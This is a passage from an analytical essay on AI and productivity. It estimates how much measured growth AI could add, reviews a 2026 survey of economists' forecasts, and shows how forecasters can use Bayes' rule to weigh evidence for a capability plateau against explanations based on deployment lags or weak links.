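The first number is 0.5% to 3.5%, according to Narayanan's slides. For the second, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of 15% to 30% in field experiments. If an hour with AI does the work of an hour and a quarter, it saves 15 minutes, or 25%. Their review also found larger gains in controlled experiments, but over 70% of the experimental studies focused on simple, well-defined tasks. The third number is largely a guess, but half is a reasonable starting point because the office workers in the Copilot trial used some of their saved time to finish earlier.

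| Case | Hours spent using AI | Time saved per hour | Share that becomes output | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low use | 0.5% | 15% | 50% | 0.04% |
| High use | 3.5% | 25% | 50% | 0.4% |
| High use, no gains lost | 3.5% | 30% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Enough to stand out | 27% | 25% | 50% | 3.4% |

The last row is calculated from the size of the quarterly swings. With a standard deviation of 2 points, average growth over 12 quarters has a margin of error of about 1.1 points (1.96 × 2 / √12). AI would have to add that much to growth every year for three years, or about 3.4% in total, to have an even chance of producing a statistically significant change. At the assumed savings, people would need to use AI for 27% of their working hours, nearly eight times the top of Narayanan's range.

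The true threshold could be somewhat lower, because a weak quarter is often followed by a strong one and the errors partly cancel out. But the calculation also assumes a known rate of productivity growth without AI, which economists don't have. The latest annual figure of 2.1% is 0.6 points above the 2007–19 rate of 1.5%, but no higher than the average since 1947. That 0.6-point difference between baselines is about four times what AI adds in the high-use case, which is roughly 0.15 points a year when spread over three years.

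Effects should stand out sooner in industries that use AI heavily. Total factor productivity by industry would be especially useful, because it could show whether better ways of working are spreading beyond technology companies. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not publish its 2025 results until November 2026, in *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*. By then, some of the models that people had used in early 2025 were nearly two years old.

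### What a flat figure leaves open

Each explanation for a slowdown can keep the measured gain small through a different part of the formula. Under a deployment lag, people use AI for few of their hours. Under a capability shortfall, they may use it more but save little time, because they have to check and correct its work. Under a weak link, they can save plenty of time but can't turn it into output. Under a plateau, the share of hours and the time saved may rise for a while and then stop. Halving any of the formula's three numbers halves the gain, so the productivity figures don't show which one is low.

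Rapid productivity growth would be more informative than slow growth. If total factor productivity rose strongly for several years across many industries, and rose most where people used AI most, that would mean AI was good enough for a lot of real work and firms were using it well. Even then, AI capability might have reached a plateau, because firms could spend years learning to make better use of existing models.

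## How forecasters can weigh the signals together

No single data series can distinguish between the explanations for a slowdown, so forecasters have to combine several. The most detailed record of how experts do this is a survey from early 2026, in which economists expected AI to improve a great deal but the economy to change very little.

### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average to complete. About 3% of the experts they contacted finished it, and people willing to spend a day forecasting AI may think differently from those who aren't.

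Respondents chose among three scenarios for 2030. Each described what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone used it. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

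Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, puts that probability at 62% for AI experts, 55% for superforecasters and 59% for the public.

| Economists' forecasts | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
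| Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2050 | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.0% |

AI still improves in the slow scenario, so the 38.6% is not the probability of a plateau. METR's latest time horizon for the best models is about a working week, so they may already have reached the slow scenario's standard for software.

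The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year, barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years. The economists' median was still higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. The AI experts' median was also 2.5%.

The forecasts of working hours show most clearly how long a lag economists assume. Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects people to use it in less than a quarter of their working hours that year. A lag may not explain the whole gap, since work that AI does entirely alone takes up nobody's hours. But if firms were letting AI do most jobs alone, growth would presumably be well above 3.3%.

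Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion to explain why growth would stay modest, comparing AI with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres, which are closer to weak links. Some of the other factors they mentioned, ageing populations and trade wars, would hold back growth whatever happened to AI. A forecast of 2.5% combines all of these, so readers can't tell from it how long a lag any one economist expects.

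### Where forecasters disagree

Karger and colleagues also broke down the total variance in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. Disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 16.1% of it, and disagreement about how likely each scenario was accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Two economists who agreed completely about AI progress could therefore still disagree about growth.

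This calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. That probably matters little, because expected growth differs by only 0.6 points between them. The survey's prominent display of historical data is a more serious concern, because it may have pulled everyone's forecasts towards past values.

The blogger Bayesian Investor expects much faster growth than the median respondent, and thinks most of the difference for 2030 may come from how fast AI spreads. The blogger expects AI's macroeconomic effects to become obvious around early 2030.

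Sarma and colleagues, in their review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence, likewise treat the speed of diffusion as one of three main points of disagreement, and warn that it may be hard to settle gradually. People who expect rapid diffusion cite how quickly users signed up for ChatGPT, while those who expect slow diffusion cite the lack of clear gains in national statistics. Both facts are consistent with either view, since a technology can spread quickly and still take years to produce measurable gains. People who expect rapid diffusion also argue that much more capable systems could solve their own deployment problems, in which case today's delays would be a poor guide to future ones.

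The other two disagreements are about capability. One is whether current methods are enough to reach general intelligence, and the other is how fast AI will improve once it can do much of the research itself. The second dominated the November 2026 debate on Patel's podcast between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems make many years of progress in a few months by finding better and better ways to use a fixed stock of computing power. Kokotajlo thought this was much more likely than Erdil did. He also thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

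Neither position implies a plateau. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, much sooner than the three decades he and Tamay Besiroglu gave Patel for artificial general intelligence in an earlier episode. According to Sarma and colleagues, Kokotajlo pushed his forecast back from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, but a year later he again expected superintelligence in 2027. When well-informed people revise their dates this much, a change in one person's forecast is weak evidence about AI itself.

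Track records can help forecasters decide whose forecasts to trust, but they are short. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the other groups, and continued to in the second year. This is a reason to give slightly less weight to the superforecasters' 55%, but little reason to discount their growth forecasts, which depend on economics as well as AI.

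### Updating the probability of a plateau

A forecaster can combine the signals with Bayes' rule. Suppose "plateau" means that the best models improved at less than a quarter of their earlier rate over the past year. Then for each new signal,

new odds against a plateau = old odds × (chance of the signal without a plateau / chance of the signal with one)

All the chances below are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees can substitute others.

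A forecaster starts with a 50% chance of a plateau. The first signal is that AI use is growing more slowly. This is about equally likely with or without a plateau, because slow deployment can produce the same usage curve as stalled capability. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the probability stays at about 50%.

Next, a broad capability index rises on trend. If this is five times as likely without a plateau as with one, the odds against a plateau become 5 to 1, and the probability of a plateau falls to 1/6, or 17%. Scores on tests of real work then rise too. If that is four times as likely without a plateau as with one, and the two signals are independent, the odds against a plateau rise to 20 to 1 and its probability falls to 5%.

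But the signals are unlikely to be independent. Developers might train their models on material that resembles both kinds of test, or the testers might give newer models better tools. Either could raise both sets of scores even if the models improved little. The table shows 100 hypothetical cases with no plateau and 100 with one.

| What happens | Cases without a plateau | Cases with a plateau |
|---|---|---|
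| The index rises on trend | 90 | 18 |
| Real-work scores rise | 80 | 20 |
| Both rise | 75 | 10 |

Considered separately, the index is five times as likely to rise without a plateau as with one (90 cases against 18), and real-work scores are four times as likely to (80 against 20). But when the index has risen, real-work scores also rise in 75 of the 90 cases without a plateau (83%) and 10 of the 18 with one (56%), so the second signal is only 1.5 times as likely without a plateau. Adding it raises the odds against a plateau from 5:1 to 7.5:1 and lowers the probability of a plateau to about 12%.

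Multiplying by the full 4 would count the same evidence twice, and the error grows with more signals. If a forecaster treated ten benchmark results from one model release as independent, and each was twice as likely without a plateau, even odds would become 1,024 to 1 against a plateau. But a single flaw in how the developer ran the tests could have inflated all ten results.

Agreement among experts has the same problem. The four groups in the survey gave similar probabilities of moderate or rapid progress, but they had read about many of the same models. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. They also rate AI investment as one of the more robust signals, but note that the firms spending the most tend to make the boldest predictions.

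Growth figures add very little to this calculation. Based on the survey's medians, economists would expect growth of about 2.8% a year if they knew progress would be moderate or rapid, and 2.0% if they knew it would be slow. Their uncertainty in either case has a standard deviation of around 1.4 percentage points. If outcomes are normally distributed, actual growth of 2.5% would be 1.05 times as likely under moderate or rapid progress as under slow progress, and growth of 3.5% would be about 1.5 times as likely.

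The result also depends on the forecaster's initial estimate. After the same two signals, someone who began with an 80% chance of a plateau would still be at 35%, while someone who began at 20% would be at 3%.

### Telling the other explanations apart

A low probability of a plateau doesn't show what is holding back use. Rising scores are about equally likely whether the main obstacle is a capability shortfall, a deployment lag or a weak link, since the models are improving in all three cases. If the three were equally likely before the update, they remain so afterward, at about 29% each.

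Once a forecaster has ruled out a plateau, separating the other explanations for low AI use takes evidence about particular work. Suppose audit firms make little use of AI. Researchers give a model everything it needs for an audit, and experienced auditors approve its work. A few firms then use the model throughout their audits for a year, but complete no more audits than before.

| | Shortfall | Lag | Weak link |
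|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that auditors approve the model's work | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Probability after the approval | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Chance that the pilot firms complete no more audits | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Probability after the pilot | 6% | 19% | 75% |

The first result nearly rules out a shortfall but can't distinguish a lag from a weak link. The second can, because firms that were merely slow to adopt the model should produce more once they use it fully. If output doesn't rise, the audits may be held up by something AI doesn't affect, such as the wait for clients' documents. The probability of a lag stays at 19% because the pilot firms may not have finished reorganising.

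Comparing wages across occupations is a cruder test. AI Frontiers suggests that if copywriters' pay falls while pay for nurses, teachers and tradespeople holds up, AI is automating easy tasks but not hard ones. That pattern would be consistent with AI not being capable enough for the harder jobs. But nurses' pay would also hold up if hospitals were slow to adopt a capable system, so the wage test works best alongside a direct test of what the model can do.

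### September 2025 and December 2026

Applying the method to two real dates shows how much the evidence has changed. Both calculations start at even odds because they concern different years. The factors are judgements, and a factor below 1 makes a plateau more likely.

| Date and signal | Factor against a plateau | Probability of a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| **September 2025** | | 50% |
| AI use dips at large US firms | 1 | 50% |
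| GPT-5 disappoints many users | 0.5 | 67% |
| METR's time horizon keeps growing | 3 | 40% |
| **December 2026** | | 50% |
| Epoch AI's index sets a record above its trend | 5 | 17% |
| Scores on real-work tests rise sharply | 1.5 | 12% |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss falls faster | 2 | 6% |
| AI solves many well-known open problems in mathematics | 2 | 3% |

In September 2025, it was reasonable to worry about a plateau. METR's result gets a factor of 3 rather than 5 because it came from a single set of tasks and GPT-5's horizon was only modestly longer than o3's. The Remote Labor Index, the test on freelance projects, had no published results yet.

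It was still a mistake to treat the dip in firms' AI use as further evidence. A forecaster who gave the dip a factor of 0.5 would have put the chance of a plateau at 57%, or 80% if they had also ignored METR.

By December 2026 the evidence against a plateau was much stronger and came from more varied sources. Pretraining loss and mathematics each get a factor of only 2 because they partly reflect the same improvements as the index. If a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that a shared flaw makes all four signals worthless, the probability of a plateau rises from 3% to about 6%.

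The 3% is only the chance that models had already stopped improving. Forecasters need a separate estimate of the chance that they will stop in 2027, which could be much higher because developers might run short of data, electricity or money.

The evidence on the other explanations was mixed at both dates. METR's first trial with programmers, published in July 2025, favoured a shortfall over a lag in that kind of work. By December 2026 the best agent still failed most of the freelance projects, so a shortfall remained likely in much of that work. But most US firms that used AI had not changed how they operated, which suggests a lag wherever the models were already good enough.

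### Precautions

Forecasters should write down what would count as a plateau before the results arrive. One possible rule is to call 2027 a plateau if the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by less than 3.5 points that year, a quarter of its trend rate, on tests where the top models still get many solvable questions wrong. Without a rule like this, people can treat any disappointing release as evidence of a plateau or dismiss it, depending on what they already expected. Erdil's predictions are similarly easy to check. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

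Sarma and colleagues caution against thresholds that would automatically trigger government action. AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy, and experts often disagree about what a milestone means once it is reached. These problems matter less for a forecaster, who only has to change a probability. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks or automates more than half of AI research.

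Surveys and tests should also keep at least one series unchanged. When the Census Bureau broadened its question about AI in 2025, it could have asked a random half of firms the old question for another year to show how much of any later rise came from the new wording. Testers who give new models better tools can run an older model with the same tools to separate the effect of the tools from improvement in the models.

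Capability and adoption need separate forecasts. Suppose a forecaster expects the share of tasks AI can do to rise from 40% to 60% in a year, and the share of those tasks for which firms have deployed it to rise from 10% to 12%. AI use should then rise from 4% to 7.2% of all tasks. If use reaches only 5%, that total doesn't show which forecast was wrong. But if tests confirm that AI can do 60% of tasks, firms must have deployed it for only about 8% of them, and the forecaster was too optimistic about adoption. Karger and colleagues apply the same idea in their survey by asking for economic forecasts under each level of capability.

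Anyone who blames slow adoption on a lag should also set a date by which the lag should have ended. For audits, the prediction might be that half of large firms will use AI throughout their work within four years of a model passing the auditors' test. Suppose this is 80% likely if the problem is a lag, but only 20% likely if the test missed some skill that real audits require. Missing the date is then four times as likely if the test missed a skill as it is if the problem is a lag. If the date passes without that level of adoption, a forecaster who had thought the two explanations equally likely should lower the chance of a lag to 20%. If the forecaster moves the date back instead, slow adoption will never count as evidence against a lag.
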